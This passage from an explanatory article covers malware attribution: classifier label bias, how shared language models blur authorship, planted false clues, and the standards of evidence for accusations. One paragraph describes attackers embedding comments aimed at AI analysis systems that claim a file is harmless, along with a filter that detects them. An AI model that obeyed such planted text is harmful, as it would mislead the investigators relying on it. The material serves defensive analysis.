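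Labels that attribute malware to a group generally come from analysts' reports, not from confessions or court findings. A classifier trained and tested on these labels learns to reproduce the analysts' judgments, so high accuracy doesn't show that the analysts were right. If they attributed one group's malware to another, the classifier would repeat the error and the test would count the error as a correct answer. Security companies also draw the boundaries between groups differently, and the same group may have several names.

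Accuracy can also be misleading because versions of one program are very similar. A classifier trained on six of the eight FunkSec samples could probably attribute the other two correctly by recognising their shared code, without having learned anything that would identify the group's next program. A fairer test would put all versions of a program in either the training set or the test set, and check whether the classifier recognised a different program by the same group. Tests of classifiers that name models take the same precaution when they keep all the solutions to one task together.

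Evidence from malware with known individual authors is even scarcer. Caliskan and colleagues tested only 13 programs from a hacker forum, far too few to justify identifying an unknown attacker from style alone.

Attributing malware to a group is harder than attributing contest entries, because a group's members join, leave and share code. A classifier may recognise a component that the group bought from someone else and attribute every other buyer's malware to the same group. The result can still help an analyst find which attacks used the component, as long as nobody treats it as a list of the group's attacks.

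### When attackers use the same model

Language models could make it harder to tell human authors apart, since two strangers who use the same model may produce similar code. If a test finds a match in 60% of pairs of programs by the same attacker and in 2% of pairs by different attackers, a match is 30 times as likely when the attacker is the same.

Now suppose that half of the pairs by different attackers come from people who use the same model, and that the test finds a match in 30% of those. The overall rate of false matches becomes:

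0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

A match is now only 3.75 times as likely when the attacker is the same as when the attacker is different. These rates are invented, and no study here measures the real ones for malware. The calculation shows how quickly a shared source of style could weaken this kind of evidence, even if the test still matched attackers to their own work as well as before.

Conversely, investigators may mistake one attacker for two if the attacker switches models. According to Gadget, Kaspersky's experts warn that models can rewrite malware in different programming languages, which would remove most of the code that investigators use to link one program to another.

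The person prompting the model still makes some of the choices. The points system in Rubrik's example came from the prompts, so a second program with the same comments might come from the same attacker, or from someone who found the same prompt on a forum. The debugging information in the FunkSec samples contains internal project names such as "Funksec" and "Darkfunk", which link the builds to one another whether or not a model wrote the code.

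An attacker's behaviour can also provide evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the code. In the Huntress case, the attacker used a familiar sequence of steps and two existing tools as well as the new script. The script's file hash is unlikely to appear in another attack, because the attacker can easily have a new version written, but the steps and tools may recur. Since many attackers share them, this evidence is also not enough on its own to attribute an attack.

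Mass production creates a similar problem. Kaye's team used to find tens of mobile apps in a single advertising fraud campaign and now finds hundreds, many with technical features in common. Those features might mean that one gang made the apps, or only that several gangs gave the same model similar instructions. Shared payment accounts or servers would be a better reason to group the apps.

### Planted clues

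Malware authors already falsify information about their programs' origin. One of Unit 42's samples posed as a Dropbox installer and had a digital signature naming Dropbox, Inc. Another imitated part of 360 Total Security and copied the product's Chinese-language name. These disguises were presumably meant to fool victims and security software, but an analyst who trusted the Chinese name might also conclude that the developer spoke Chinese.

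An attacker could easily plant false evidence that a language model wrote a piece of malware, for example by pasting in a comment that sounds like a chatbot, adding a provider's address that the program never contacts, or putting a model's name in the filename. Imitating a model's style throughout a program takes more effort, but Quiring and colleagues showed that targeted edits can make a classifier mistake one programmer's code for another's. An attacker might plant such evidence to blame a rival, embarrass a provider or waste investigators' time.

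Some details that make experiments unreliable are useful leads in an investigation. Usernames in filenames spoiled the test of whether style survives compilation, but they could help an investigator identify a malware author. They can also mislead the investigator, because the author can type any name, so a username needs support from a source the author didn't control.

Where clues come from matters more than how many there are. One person could add a comment, a filename and a prompt to the same program in a minute. A provider's log is harder to fake because the attacker can't edit it, but an attacker who uses someone else's account would create a genuine record that implicates an innocent person.

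Attackers also write text for automated analysts. One of CAIRN's filters searches for strings that address AI analysis systems, such as a comment saying that nothing in the file is suspicious. An investigator who asks a language model to judge where a program came from should therefore treat everything in the file as possible manipulation. Kaye's team has a person review every conclusion before it leaves the company.

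### How much proof an accusation needs

Defenders can block malware without attributing it. The 12 samples that reached Unit 42's customers set off the same defences as conventional malware, and Huntress recommends watching for the attacker's actions instead of trying to recognise AI-written code. A company under attack can usually leave attribution until later.

An investigator needs some reason to think a provider has relevant records before asking it to preserve its logs. But a mistaken request mainly wastes time, as long as the provider doesn't suspend an account or reveal its owner because of the request alone. A weak match from a style classifier could therefore reasonably help an investigator decide which provider to ask first.

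A public accusation can ruin someone's reputation or provoke a dispute between countries, so it needs strong evidence. In court, a civil claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove a criminal charge beyond reasonable doubt. US federal judges also consider whether an expert's method is testable and has a known error rate.

Attribution by style does badly on that last point. An expert who quoted 95% accuracy from a benchmark of unedited programs by known models would be giving the court the error rate for a different task. The signs in Huntress's report have no published error rate.

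Even a correct error rate is easy to misuse. Suppose a provider compares a malicious script with code from a million accounts, using a test that wrongly matches one account in 10,000. It should expect about 100 false matches, plus the attacker's account if that is among the million. Without other evidence, the owner of a matching account would have about a 99% chance of being innocent, but a prosecutor could mistakenly put that chance at 1 in 10,000. An exact match on a long, unusual passage would be far stronger evidence, although the attacker might have used a stolen account.

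Many forensic scientists avoid this mistake by reporting a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. An expert might testify that a script's features are five times as likely to appear in code from one particular model as in code from another. The court would weigh this with the other evidence in the case. The expert would also have to say which other models and human-written scripts the comparison included, since a different selection could change the ratio.

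Another expert must be able to repeat the analysis. This is possible if the first expert used a fixed classifier and kept its training data and a copy of the malware. It is harder if the first expert used a commercial chatbot to attribute the code, because the provider may change or withdraw the model before the case reaches court.
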